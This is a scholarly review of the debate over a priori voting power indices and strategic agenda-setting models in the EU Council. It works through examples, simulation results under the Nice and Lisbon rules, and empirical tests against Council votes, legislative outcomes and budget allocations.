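The first two indices differ less than these descriptions suggest. The Shapley–Shubik index also results if all the governments share one probability of voting yes, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Leech's *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* shows that the Banzhaf measure results even if each government draws its own probability in the same way, because the draws are independent and average one half. An analyst who knows nothing about the governments still has to decide whether to treat their inclinations as linked.

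### Two ways to divide up the possibilities

Garrett and Tsebelis attacked this weakness in the second of their 1999 articles, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, objecting that the results depend on how the analyst divides up the possible states of the world.

An invented example, not one of theirs, shows how large the effect can be. It again has the Commission and seven governments, and a law needs the Commission's consent and five governments' votes. One analyst treats every pattern of votes as equally likely. To measure a member's power, another analyst treats every number of yes votes among the other seven members, from zero to seven, as equally likely, then divides each number's probability evenly among the patterns that produce it. The second method gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

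| Treated as equally likely | Commission pivotal | Each government pivotal | Commission's share | Each government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern of votes | 29/128 = 0.227 | 15/128 = 0.117 | 0.216 | 0.112 |
| Every number of yes votes | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/56 = 0.089 | 0.375 | 0.089 |

The Commission has about twice a government's power on the first calculation and more than four times on the second. Neither analyst has used any information about what the members want.

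Garrett and Tsebelis criticised the strategic power index with an example of their own. Its inventors treated the European Parliament as a single actor, equally likely to be at any of eight points on the policy line. But if the individual members are equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the position of the middle member has a bell-shaped distribution around the centre. With 626 members on a line from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is only about 0.02.

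In their reply, *The Strategic Power Index*, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2002) pointed out that changing the distribution might change the players' scores without changing how power is divided between them. We can check this in the game where the Commission makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to one other player. If the other player is equally likely to hold any position, the strategic indices are 0.59 for the Commission and 0.32 for the other player. If the other player is a Parliament that always sits at the midpoint, they are 5/7 (0.71) and 3/7 (0.43). Both scores rise because the two players now block each other a quarter of the time rather than a third. The Commission's share of their combined score falls only slightly, from 65 to 62.5 per cent.

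Schmidtchen and Steunenberg were therefore right about this game, but they also said that finding the correct distribution was basically an empirical question. That concedes much of the critics' point, because an analyst who needs evidence to choose the distribution is no longer relying on ignorance. They could have given a better answer: the number of seats in Parliament is in the treaty, so a designer behind the veil of ignorance may use that number.

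Policy lines raise a further difficulty, because the probabilities depend on the scale used. Suppose a limit on cars' fuel use may lie anywhere from 5 to 10 litres per 100 kilometres. If every value is equally likely, the chance of a limit stricter than 7.5 litres is one half. The same range can be written as 10 to 20 kilometres per litre. If every value on that scale is equally likely, the chance becomes two thirds. Napel and Widgrén warned that the uniform assumption in the strategic index depends in this way on the analyst's choice of scale. Felsenthal and Machover accept that treating all possibilities as equally likely can lead to contradictions when there are infinitely many, but maintain that it is safe for a finite list such as the patterns of votes.

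### Measurement without theory?

In *The Voting Power Approach: Measurement without Theory*, the economist Max Albert (2003) argued that a scientific theory must include claims about the world that could turn out to be false, and that the theory of voting power has none. He called it a branch of probability theory that "can safely be ignored by political scientists", and said its users could not decide whether they were doing political science or political philosophy. The year before, at a conference in Saarbrücken, Albert had been the discussant for a paper by Dennis Leech and Machover on the Council's voting threshold.

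Albert also rejected the principle of insufficient reason. Coin-toss voting in a large electorate produces a bell-shaped distribution of yes votes, clustered tightly around one half. But the principle could also be applied directly to the number of yes votes, making every number equally likely. If nothing is known about the voters, Albert wrote, the choice between the two is a matter of taste.

Felsenthal and Machover answered with the example of a body of 20 voters. All 20 can vote yes in only one way, but they can split ten to ten in 184,756 ways. They argued that someone who knew nothing about the voters would not offer the same odds on both events, so it is rational to give each of the 1,048,576 patterns equal probability. They accused Albert of creating the problem by moving to an infinitely large electorate, where the principle is unsafe.

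That accusation fails, because the same choice arises with eight voters, as the Commission example shows. The betting argument also proves less than it seems to. Suppose the 20 voters announce their votes one by one, and the first 19 say yes. The chance that the last voter also says yes is one half if every pattern is equally likely, but 20/21 if every number of yes votes is equally likely. Someone who knew nothing about the voters would surely start to suspect, after 19 yes votes, that the proposal was popular. Treating every pattern as equally likely rules out that suspicion in advance, which amounts to a firm belief that the votes are unconnected.

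Felsenthal and Machover add that information theory supports them, through the principle of choosing the probability distribution with the greatest entropy, or uncertainty. But without further constraints, this principle spreads probability evenly over whatever list of outcomes the analyst starts with. If the list contains voting patterns, members vote as if each tossed a fair coin, but if it contains the possible numbers of yes votes, the result is Albert's alternative.

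In *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, Leech (2003) tried to do without the principle. Some findings need no probabilities. His examples include eight countries that together elected one director of the International Monetary Fund. Spain had 30,739 votes, Venezuela 26,841 and Mexico 26,108, while five Central American countries had 9,301 between them. A simple majority was 46,495. Any two of the three large members could reach it, but none could reach it with only the five small ones. Every index therefore gives the five no voting power and the other three equal power, despite their unequal votes.

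For less clear-cut cases, Leech proposed counting every pattern once because every member has the right to vote either way. The number of patterns in which a member is pivotal then describes what the rules allow, not what is likely. This is a sound reason for including every pattern but a weaker one for weighting them equally, since members keep that right even if some patterns hardly ever occur.

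Christian List offered a different defence in the forum *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*, which collected the replies to Albert by Felsenthal, Machover and colleagues. He compared power indices with indices of income inequality. An inequality index predicts nothing by itself, yet social scientists would be unwise to ignore it, because it summarises something they want to explain or judge. The comparison addresses Albert's charge of irrelevance. It also suggests a limit, since inequality indices can disagree on how to rank two countries, and a user then has to say which aspect of inequality matters. Albert published a rejoinder, also called *The Voting Power Approach* (2004), in the journal's next issue.

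### A forecast, a description or a standard

The participants in this exchange were often arguing about different claims, because the statement that France had a Banzhaf measure of 10/32 in 1958 can mean several things. As a forecast, it means that France would be pivotal in about 31 per cent of the votes the Council actually took. The criticisms by Albert and by Garrett and Tsebelis both weaken this reading, but the founders of the field did not intend it. Coleman wrote in 1971 that the assumptions of equal probability and independence suited the analysis of formal rules, but gave no basis for predicting behaviour when more was known about the members.

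As a description of the voting rule, the figure means that France is pivotal in 10 of the 32 patterns of the other members' votes. No evidence about governments could refute this. But it is also true that France is pivotal in 168 of the 720 orders in which the six members can join a coalition. Description alone gives a designer no reason to base a constitution on one count rather than the other.

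The figure can also serve as a standard of equal treatment, which is its most important use for designers. Albert objected that nobody considers it unfair for a shareholder with more shares to have more power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the theory does not determine what is fair. If a constitution is meant to give members equal power, or unequal power in some chosen proportion, the theory can be used to work out how.

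The criticism about dividing up the possibilities only partly undermines this normative use. France and Italy had equal votes in 1958, so they have equal power under any assumption that treats the members alike, whether or not their votes are correlated. Luxembourg has no power under any assumption. But when a designer asks how much more power one member should have than another, the answer can depend on the probabilities, as it does for the Commission and the seven governments.

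### Testing the coin toss on elections

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) accepted that a constitution should ignore passing political preferences. They remarked that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for being far from the political centre. But they thought an a priori assumption should at least be right on average, and they tested the assumption that votes are like coin tosses against election results.

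Their test relies on how the closeness of elections changes as the electorate grows. If n voters toss fair coins, the winning side's margin, as a share of the vote, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so large electorates should have much closer elections. The chance that one vote is decisive also falls in proportion to 1/√n, but if closeness does not depend on size, that chance falls much faster, in proportion to 1/n. The table compares fair coins with an election in which forecasters expect one party to win 52 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of three percentage points.

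| Voters | Chance that one vote is decisive, fair coins | Chance that one vote is decisive, forecast of 52 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 940 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 94,000 |

Gelman and his colleagues fitted a curve to the vote in every American state at each presidential election from 1960 to 2000, with the margin proportional to nᵅ. The coin-toss model predicts an α of −0.5, and α would be 0 if the margin were unrelated to size. The best fit was −0.16. They repeated the analysis for both houses of American state legislatures, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

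The researchers used a simulation to show why. They shifted each year's results so that the national vote was tied, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random and grouped them into imaginary states. This removed national swings and the tendency of neighbouring districts to vote alike. The best fit was now −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts. Real voters respond to the same recessions and scandals, so a large state does not behave like many small independent ones. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, but its result was not noticeably easier to predict.

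For large electorates, this is strong evidence against using the coin toss as a forecast. It also weakens the case for the normative standard when the aim is to equalise the power of citizens in countries of different sizes, because the proposal to weight countries by the square root of their population depends on the 1/√n rule. Gelman and his colleagues concluded that weights proportional to population are roughly fair.

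They also replied to Leech that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Some models give every voter the same standing but assume that neighbours tend to vote alike, and these can produce the 1/√n rule, the 1/n rule or anything in between. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) had already argued in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that power indices, though often presented as mathematical definitions, depend on statistical models of voting.

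### What changes in a small council

The election data do not test a council of 15 or 27 ministers. The approximation that Gelman and his colleagues use works only with more than about 100 voters, and their data concern citizens choosing representatives, not representatives voting on laws. The error from assuming independence is also smaller in a small body. With 15 equal members and simple majority, a member is pivotal with probability 0.21 if the others vote by independent coin tosses and 0.07 if every number of yes votes is equally likely, a ratio of about three. With a million voters, the ratio is about 800.

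But the passage probability can be very sensitive to correlation even in a small council, if the threshold is high:

| Council with equal votes | Passage probability, fair coins | Passage probability, every number of yes votes equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 7 members, 5 needed | 0.227 | 0.375 |
| 27 members, 20 needed | 0.010 | 0.286 |

If members vote by coin toss, enlarging the council cuts a proposal's chance of passing by a factor of more than 20, although the required majority is only slightly higher. If their votes are correlated as the last column assumes, enlargement has little effect. This weakens Felsenthal and Machover's best answer to Albert's charge that their theory predicts nothing. In 2001 they calculated how far the Treaty of Nice would reduce the passage probability in a Council of 27, and predicted that, unless the threshold was lowered considerably, the Council would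 tend to "get bogged down in immobilism". They rightly call this a testable forecast, but much of it comes from the assumption of independence and not from the treaty.

A laboratory experiment gives the indices more support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, the experimenters gave participants blocks of votes and let them bargain in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the power of the blocks, whereas other indices and the simple share of votes did not. But the experimenters had deliberately reduced or eliminated political forces other than vote trading, so the result shows that the indices can work when members have no lasting loyalties, a condition that Garrett and Tsebelis say the Council does not meet.

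### Correlated votes and new measures

Later theorists have mostly tried to make the assumption about probabilities explicit. *Voting power derives from the poll distribution* (2007) found a serious discrepancy between the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices for member states under the EU's proposed Constitutional Treaty. It concluded that axioms, the general conditions a good index should satisfy, gave no compelling reason to prefer either index, and that the choice should depend on how likely each possible result of a vote is.

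Even good data on correlation might not be enough to choose between the two indices. Suppose members vote yes or no in random order, and the decisive member is the one whose vote either passes the proposal or makes its passage impossible. Each member's chance of being decisive then equals its Shapley–Shubik index, even if all the votes are fair coin tosses. This also holds when votes are correlated, provided that patterns with the same number of yes votes are equally likely. The two indices therefore also differ in how they define a decisive vote.

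Arash Abizadeh's recursive measure, the subject of *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, changes that definition by giving credit for partial contributions. This may better describe what a voter contributes to a result, but the problem of probabilities remains, because anyone who averages contributions over many patterns of votes must still decide how much each pattern counts.

Voting records could settle the dispute about forecasts. In a council of seven, a unanimous yes would occur once in 128 votes if each member independently had an even chance of voting yes, and once in eight if every number of yes votes were equally likely. Records from a comparable body would show which rate is closer to the actual one, as long as they included proposals that governments dropped because they expected to lose.

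A designer cannot use voting records to decide which standard of equal treatment a constitution should adopt, but can check whether the choice matters by calculating power under several assumptions that treat the members alike. The choice hardly matters for France in the Council of 1958, because its Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are almost the same. It matters a great deal for the Commission with its veto, and in that case the designer would need evidence of how votes are correlated in similar bodies and a reason for preferring one definition of a decisive vote.

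## How far agenda setting changes each member's share of power

The Commission's right of proposal can change policy without changing how the governments share power among themselves. An index calculated for the Council alone still gives the correct shares if the right of proposal reduces every government's influence by the same fraction, but not if small states lose a larger or smaller fraction than large ones. Napel and Widgrén knew of no systematic calculation of these losses for the real Council, with its unequal votes, and made one in their 2011 study of the consultation procedure.

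### A billion random draws

They compared two voting rules for a Council of 27. The Nice rule required 255 of 345 votes, of which Germany had 29 and Malta 3. It also set conditions on the number of states and their population, but these almost never changed the result. The Lisbon rule, which replaced it, requires the support of at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal takes at least four states. Under the population condition, Germany counts for 82 million people and Malta for 0.4 million.

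In each of a billion draws, a computer picks a status quo and the governments' ideal points independently and at random on a line from 0 to 1. It also gives the Commission an ideal point, then works out what policy the consultation procedure will produce if the Commission foresees the Council's response. Napel and Widgrén again measured power as sensitivity, but this time they ignored how far the policy would move. A government's strategic power is the share of draws in which a small change in its ideal point would change the policy.

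The line of seven governments can illustrate the four kinds of outcome:

| Status quo | Commission's ideal point | Policy | Whose preference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | anywhere | 4 | nobody's |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | the Commission's |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | government 3's |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | government 1's |

With the status quo at 4, blocking minorities on both sides prevent any change. With the status quo at 1, a Commission at 4 gets what it wants, while a Commission at 8 can move policy only to 5, the furthest point government 3 will accept. In the last row, every government wants to move further than the Commission does. The Council would unanimously amend any proposal below 1, so the Commission proposes 1, which government 1 will not agree to change.

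For a move to the right, government 3 is pivotal in the Council in all four rows, but its preference affects the policy in only one. If Napel and Widgrén had counted every draw in which a government was pivotal in the Council, the governments' shares would have equalled the Shapley–Shubik index. Any difference between the index and strategic power therefore comes from draws like those in the other three rows.

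The results also depend on what the Commission wants. In one version of the model, a single commissioner, whose views are unrelated to those of the governments, decides the Commission's position. In another, the 27 commissioners decide by simple majority, as the treaty provides, and each shares the views of the government that chose them. The Commission's ideal point is then the Council's median, the position of the fourteenth government out of 27.

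### How accurate are the indices?

The table gives three states' shares of the power of all 27 governments, in per cent.

| | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Strategic power, independent Commission | Strategic power, Commission at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Nice | 7.78 | 8.74 | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Romania, Nice | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| Malta, Nice | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
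| Germany, Lisbon | 11.46 | 15.46 | 15.42 | 17.69 |
| Romania, Lisbon | 4.12 | 4.11 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Malta, Lisbon | 1.58 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

With an independent Commission and the Lisbon rule, the Shapley–Shubik index is within 1 per cent of every state's strategic share. The index is less accurate under the Nice rule, where Malta's strategic share is 7.8 per cent higher than its index and Germany's is 2.1 per cent lower. With the Commission at the median, the index is almost exact under Nice, but under Lisbon Malta's strategic share is 62.7 per cent lower than its index and Germany's is 14.4 per cent higher.

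Three of the four comparisons support the defenders, or at least those who use the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index does much worse under Lisbon. Even with an independent Commission, Germany's strategic share is 35 per cent higher than its Banzhaf index and Malta's is 52 per cent lower. This is partly because the model places independent ideal points on a single line, which makes every ordering of the governments equally likely, as the Shapley–Shubik index also assumes. The test therefore favours that index, but it still gives little support to Felsenthal and Machover, who recommend the Banzhaf measure. For Malta under Lisbon, the choice of index makes a bigger difference than agenda setting does.

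The one bad result in four matters more than the count suggests, because the index fails when the Commission decides by simple majority and the Council uses the Lisbon rule, as the treaty prescribes. Napel and Widgrén report that the numbers hardly change if the commissioners' views are independent of the governments' but the commissioners still decide by majority. The error arises because the median commissioner is usually near the centre of the line, which is also true of 27 independent commissioners. The practical damage is small, however, because the Lisbon Treaty left the consultation procedure mainly for competition law.

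Napel and Widgrén note that if commissioners took instructions from their governments despite the treaty, each government could claim 1/27 of the Commission's power. Their figures imply that this would shift power away from the large states, although they say the opposite. With the Commission at the median under Lisbon, Germany's share would fall from 17.7 to 8.6 per cent, and Malta's would rise from 0.3 to 2.5 per cent.

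### Why the Commission affects large and small states differently

Under the Lisbon rule, a small state is usually pivotal because it is the fifteenth state to join a coalition. Germany is more often pivotal because its population brings the coalition up to the required share. Napel and Widgrén (2009) found in *Strategic A Priori Power in the European Union's Codecision Procedure* that in those cases Germany is most often the nineteenth to join. If 27 ideal points are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the fifteenth is at 0.54 on average and the nineteenth at 0.68.

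Suppose the status quo is at 0.8 and the Commission wants 0.5. If Malta is pivotal at 0.54, it will accept anything down to 0.28, so the Commission gets its ideal point and Malta's preference has no effect. If Germany is pivotal at 0.68, it will accept nothing below 0.56, so the Commission proposes 0.56 and Germany's preference determines the policy. The index counts both governments as pivotal and therefore understates the power of large states relative to small ones. Napel and Widgrén call this the agenda power bias, which is strongest when the Commission is near the centre.

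Two other biases make the index overstate the power of large states. One arises when the Council is divided. Nothing can change if the status quo lies between the government pivotal for moves to the left and the one pivotal for moves to the right. Large states tend to be further from the centre when they are pivotal, which widens this range, so they lose more of their apparent influence to deadlock.

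The other bias arises when the Commission wants something outside the range of the governments' ideal points. The government at the edge of the range may then determine the policy, as government 1 did in the example. Every state has the same 1/27 chance of being the leftmost, however many votes it has. Malta gains considerably, since it is pivotal inside the Council less than 1 per cent of the time. A Commission at the median is never outside the range, so this bias disappears.

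The accuracy of the Shapley–Shubik index depends on whether the biases happen to cancel. They nearly cancel under the Lisbon rule when the Commission is independent. Moving the Commission to the median strengthens the agenda power bias and removes one of the two biases that offset it. Napel and Widgrén warn that nobody can tell which bias will be largest under a new procedure without doing the calculation.

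### Do the errors cancel when two rules are compared?

Treaty negotiators usually want to know how much a state gains or loses from a reform. Official figures for a country's output miss some economic activity, but they can still measure growth accurately if the missing fraction stays the same. Power indices could be useful in the same way if the error for each state were the same under the old rule and the new one. The strategic results show that it is not:

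| Change in share, Nice to Lisbon | Shapley–Shubik index | Strategic power, independent Commission | Strategic power, Commission at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +77% | +80% | +102% |
| Malta | −8% | −14% | −66% |

The voting rule determines where on the line each state tends to be pivotal, so a change of rule also changes the biases. The four largest states gain a great deal on all the measures, so a negotiator could safely have relied on an index to predict that. But a Maltese negotiator who relied on the Shapley–Shubik index would have expected a small loss, when Malta might actually have lost two thirds of its share.

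A composite voting game, which Felsenthal and Machover recommended for modelling several institutions together, does not solve the problem. Napel and Widgrén added the Commission as a 28th voter, so that a law needs the support of either the Commission and a qualified majority of the Council, or a unanimous Council. This almost exactly halves every government's Banzhaf measure, so their shares stay the same. The Shapley–Shubik index does change, because small states gain pivotal positions in a unanimous Council. Malta's share under Lisbon rises from 0.75 to 0.80 per cent, further from the strategic share of 0.28 per cent. Under Nice with an independent Commission, the index overstates Malta's power by 6.2 per cent of its value instead of understating it by 7.8 per cent.

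### Power moves to the Commission

The errors are larger when the question is how much power the Council has as a whole. The total of the governments' Banzhaf measures rises from 0.42 under Nice to 1.71 under Lisbon, and every state's measure goes up. Malta's increases almost sevenfold. An analyst who looked only at these numbers would conclude that the Lisbon rule strengthens the governments. According to a press release by the Universität Bayreuth (2011), this was a widespread view. The strategic calculation gives a different answer:

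| Share of draws in which the policy depends on | Nice, independent Commission | Lisbon, independent Commission | Nice, Commission at the median | Lisbon, Commission at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a government's preference | 30% | 29% | 35% | 25% |
| the Commission's preference | 17% | 27% | 20% | 46% |
| neither, because the status quo survives | 53% | 43% | 45% | 29% |

The Lisbon rule makes it easier to pass laws, but the Commission gets most of the benefit. The lower threshold makes the pivotal government less demanding, so the Commission gets its ideal point more often. The governments' combined power hardly changes if the Commission is independent, but falls by almost a third if the Commission is at the median.

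Napel and Widgrén conclude that Coleman's passage probability is misleading here, which is a little unfair. The measure correctly shows that proposals pass more easily under Lisbon, and the mistake is to treat this as a gain in power for the governments. The composite game shows that the Commission gains power but underestimates how much, putting its share at 24 per cent under Nice and 32 per cent under Lisbon. In the strategic calculation, excluding draws in which the status quo survives, the Commission's share rises from 36 to 48 per cent if the Commission is independent, and from 36 to 65 per cent if it is at the median.

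Widgrén (2003) had found a similar effect of the threshold in *Enlargements and the Principles of Designing EU Decision-Making Procedures*, using a measure that also counts how far the policy moves. In the Council of 15, raising the threshold from 71 to 74 per cent of the votes increased the Council's power from 0.81 to 0.92 and reduced the Commission's from 0.53 to 0.48. Enlargement to 27 members, with the threshold at 71 per cent, reduced the Council's power to 0.74 and increased the Commission's to 0.59. A high threshold makes legislation harder to pass, but it also protects the governments from the agenda setter. A designer could not learn about this protection from the passage probability.

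These results favour Garrett and Tsebelis, because in this model the right to draft the text often matters more than the right to reject it.

### Using opinion surveys

All these calculations assume that the governments' preferences are independent and random, which Garrett and Tsebelis never accepted. Francesco Passarelli and Jason Barr tried to drop this assumption in a 2007 article. They estimated each member state's attitude to EU policy from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey of public opinion, and let the Commission make take-it-or-leave-it proposals in their model. A state's power then depends on both its votes and its opinions. Their 2009 article on the Lisbon Treaty also showed that a country's power can change with the Commission's preferences.

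This supports the critics' claim that the agenda affects who has power, but it does not test agenda setting as they understood it. Napel and Widgrén point out that the Commission in the 2007 model doesn't act strategically, because it picks proposals at random from one of four distributions, depending on the type of Commission, and ignores what the governments will accept. The model also leaves out the Council's right to amend. Passarelli and Barr drew real preferences from public opinion, which is an uncertain guide to what a minister wants from a particular law. Napel and Widgrén did model strategy, but without real preferences, so neither study tests the critics' whole case.

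### Codecision

Most EU laws now pass under codecision, officially called the ordinary legislative procedure. Earlier models differed on who had the advantage in its conciliation committee. Christophe Crombez treated Parliament as the agenda setter there, Bernard Steunenberg and Antoaneta Dimitrova gave that role to the Council presidency, and Tsebelis and Garrett considered Parliament and the Council equal.

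*The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision* (Napel and Widgrén 2004) also assumes that Parliament and the Council are equally skilled and patient negotiators, but finds them very unequal in power. In its model, the institution that is less eager for change gets its ideal point, because it has less to lose if the talks fail. Suppose Parliament is at 4, the middle of the line of seven. If the status quo is at 1, the Council's pivotal government is at 3, closer to the status quo than Parliament is, so the policy is 3. If the status quo is at 7, the pivotal government and the policy are both at 5, and Parliament's preference has no effect in either case.

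Parliament decides by simple majority, so its position is usually near the centre, while the Council's qualified majority makes its pivotal government less eager for change. On average, a small shift in the Council's position moves the policy by 54 per cent of that shift, compared with 4 per cent for Parliament. The exact result depends on the assumption that an actor's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the policy's distance from its ideal point. If dissatisfaction grows faster than distance, the two sides compromise, but the policy is still closer to the less eager side's ideal point.

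The 2009 paper added the real voting weights. Under the Nice rule, Germany alone had about twice as much strategic power as the whole Parliament. Under Lisbon, Parliament's power rises from 0.02 to 0.13, while the Council's rises only from 0.53 to 0.56. The Shapley–Shubik index is again a good approximation of the governments' shares. The largest error is for Malta, whose strategic share is 4.0 per cent higher than its index under Nice and 5.4 per cent lower under Lisbon. Napel and Widgrén concluded that Garrett and Tsebelis's criticism was justified, but "far less important numerically than conceptually". This is fair for the governments' shares under codecision, but it does not apply to power between institutions, since in their own results a change in the Council's rule increased Parliament's power sixfold.

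### What could settle the question

Evidence from actual laws complicates the critics' case about how power is divided between institutions. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reports that the Shapley–Shubik index gives the Commission about a third as much power as the Council under consultation, and Parliament nearly half as much as the Council under codecision. The strategic models give the Commission more than this and Parliament less. But Robert Thomson and Madeleine Hosli found that they could predict policies better by giving the Commission less power than the index does, and Parliament more.

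Thomson and Hosli used a model in which policy is an average of all actors' positions, weighted by each actor's power and how much it cares about the issue. They tried 1,681 combinations of power for the Commission and Parliament and compared the predictions with actual outcomes on controversial issues in the Council of 15. Their estimates don't directly measure strategic power, because a weight in an average differs from the ability to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Still, they are a reason not to treat the strategic figures as established facts about the EU.

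Researchers could test this better by running Napel and Widgrén's calculation on the positions that governments and the Commission actually took on many proposals, instead of on random positions, and measuring how far each government's share changes. They would also learn how often the Commission is near the Council's median, which is when the index fails for small states. The test would still assume that policies lie on a single line and that actors know one another's preferences, and Napel and Widgrén acknowledge that both assumptions are restrictive. It would also have to account for vote trading across issues, because a government that gives way on one law in return for support on another may have influence that does not appear in any model of a single vote.

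## Do power indices match what happens in the Council?

Researchers can't observe voting power directly, so they have to check power indices against things they can observe, such as recorded votes, the content of laws or the distribution of EU money.

Pajala and Widgrén (2004), in *A Priori versus Empirical Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, compared the original Banzhaf index with three versions that draw on evidence about the governments. Averaged over many issues, all three moved towards the original. Pajala and Widgrén inferred that the governments had no dominant ordering and formed no stable winning coalitions. This counts against Garrett and Tsebelis's belief that the same governments were usually central and the same ones isolated. However, when compared country by country, the average differences from the original index were still statistically significant in all three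 versions. Statistical significance doesn't show that the differences were large, so a priori power may still have been a reasonable first guess.

Badinger, Mühlböck and colleagues (2014), in *Theoretical vs. empirical power indices*, found more support for the critics. They used Council votes from 1993 to 2011 to estimate where each of the 27 governments stood on a single line, then recalculated both standard indices with connected coalitions and with governments voting in blocs. The governments' positions differed significantly, and when governments voted individually, their empirical power often differed from their a priori power. Larger blocs offset these differences for the Banzhaf index but not for the Shapley–Shubik index. Council votes show little open disagreement, which limits how informative the estimates can be.

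### A council that seldom divides

Between December 2009 and July 2019, the Council adopted laws in 1,146 recorded votes. Germany voted against or abstained in 55 of them (4.8 per cent). Only Britain and Austria did so more often, and the average for the other members was about half the German figure.

Coin-toss voting would have produced a very different record. If A is the passage probability and ψ a government's Banzhaf measure, that government would vote against the following share of the laws that pass:

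1/2 − ψ/(4A)

Under the Lisbon rule, this is about 12 per cent for Germany and 45 per cent for Malta. The Nice rule, which applied until November 2014, gives similar figures. The coin toss therefore predicts far too much dissent. It also predicts the wrong pattern, with Germany on the losing side less often than any other member state.

But these records are a poor test of influence. They include only laws that passed, so they can't show a government using its votes to stop one. A minister may also vote for an unwelcome law to avoid admitting defeat at home, or because the law isn't important enough to oppose.

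König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, investigated why governments vote yes so often. For decades the Council had adopted more than 90 per cent of the Commission's proposals, even as new members joined. Some scholars attribute this to a norm of consensus. König and Junge compared governments' positions on 48 proposals with the minutes of the final Council meetings, and found that models which treat each proposal separately could hardly explain the agreement. One reason they give for it is that the Commission tends to propose changes that all governments want to some degree, so governments disagree only about how far to go. Another is that governments can trade support between proposals that are in the same policy field or under negotiation at the same time.

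If König and Junge are right, a government may vote yes on one law in exchange for something it wants in another. Voting weights could still matter, because a government that others can easily outvote has less to trade. To find out whether the weights matter, researchers need to know what each government wanted before the bargaining began.

### Comparing positions with outcomes

Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and others collected this information for the Decision-Making in the European Union project, whose main results appeared in 2006 as *The European Union Decides*. They interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly EU officials and national diplomats in Brussels, about 66 controversial proposals that the Council discussed in 1999 and 2000. For each disputed point, the experts put the two most extreme positions at 0 and 100. They then placed the governments, the Commission, Parliament and the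 final decision on that scale.

A later round of the project includes a 2006 proposal to open national postal markets to competition. The researchers scored each government's position on a scale from 0 to 100. France, Italy and most of the newer members wanted to wait until after 2010 without fixing a date (0). Germany and Britain were among those that wanted a deadline of 2009 (100) or 2010 (80) with no exceptions. Austria and Denmark wanted a deadline of the end of 2010, with up to two more years for some countries (60), and the final law set the same terms. Two governments with few votes thus got the terms they wanted, while the four with the most votes did not.

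One case proves little, so Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, tested several models on 162 disputed points from the original 66 proposals. Their starting point was a solution to bargaining problems by the mathematician John Nash. It predicts the outcome that maximises the product of the participants' gains. In the version that allows for unequal power, the product is

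∏ (uᵢ − dᵢ)^cᵢ

Here uᵢ is the value of the outcome to participant i, dᵢ is what i could expect by chance, and cᵢ is i's bargaining weight. Suppose one government wants 0 and another wants 100, and each gains nothing if the other gets its way completely. With equal weights, the predicted outcome is 50. If the government that wants 0 has three times the other's weight, the predicted outcome is 25.

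Schneider and his colleagues used the Shapley–Shubik index for the weights and compared the results with simpler predictions:

| Prediction | Average error, in points | Exact predictions, out of 162 |
|---|---|---|
| The median position | 27.2 | 54 |
| Nash bargaining with equal weights | 21.0 | 33 |
| Nash bargaining with Shapley–Shubik weights | 25.5 | 58 |
| Nash bargaining adjusted for how much each participant cares | 19.5 | 31 |

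Adding voting power made the average prediction worse but produced many more exact hits. The weighted model did badly when governments split into two opposed camps because, unlike the equal-weight model, it does not favour compromises. Schneider and colleagues conclude that Garrett and Tsebelis underestimate the importance of votes. That is a generous reading, since the median position scored 54 exact hits without using votes. But the most accurate model also uses the Shapley–Shubik index as the chance that a participant makes the first offer, so its success is not clear evidence against the index.

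The models based on legislative procedure that Garrett and Tsebelis preferred did no better. Schneider and colleagues report that these models had predicted outcomes less accurately than bargaining models. According to König and Junge, models that treated each proposal separately had forecast too many vetoes. However, Daniel Finke and Stefanie Bailer found in 2019 that a model with an agenda setter and a status quo best explained the outcomes of the eurozone reforms after 2010.

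Bailer (2004), in *Bargaining Success in the European Union*, asked which governments succeed rather than which model predicts best. Using two new data sets, she found that votes and economic strength helped only in certain policy fields. The extremity of a government's position and its closeness to the Commission were better predictors of success, while negotiating skill and information mattered less than anecdotes suggest. Garrett and Tsebelis had made similar claims about isolated governments and the agenda setter. But part of the result is almost automatic, because a government that starts near the middle will be closer to a compromise than one that starts at the edge, whether or not it helped bring the compromise about.

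The larger data set for 1999 to 2009, with 331 disputed points from 125 proposals, does not suggest that large states dominate. When distances are weighted by how much each government cared, Germany ended up significantly further from the outcomes than other members. Germany tended to hold extreme positions and care strongly about them, which may explain this result.

### Who receives the money?

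The strongest evidence for power indices comes from the EU budget. In *What determines EU decision making?*, Kauppi and Widgrén (2004) compared each member's share of EU spending from 1976 to 2001 with its voting power and its needs. Most of the money went to farmers and poorer regions, so if the official principles of need determined the allocation, states with large farm sectors or low incomes should have received more. Kauppi and Widgrén attributed at least 60 per cent of spending to power politics and the rest to these principles. When they used power measures that allowed for some governments having similar preferences and voting together, the share explained by power rose to as much as 90 per cent.

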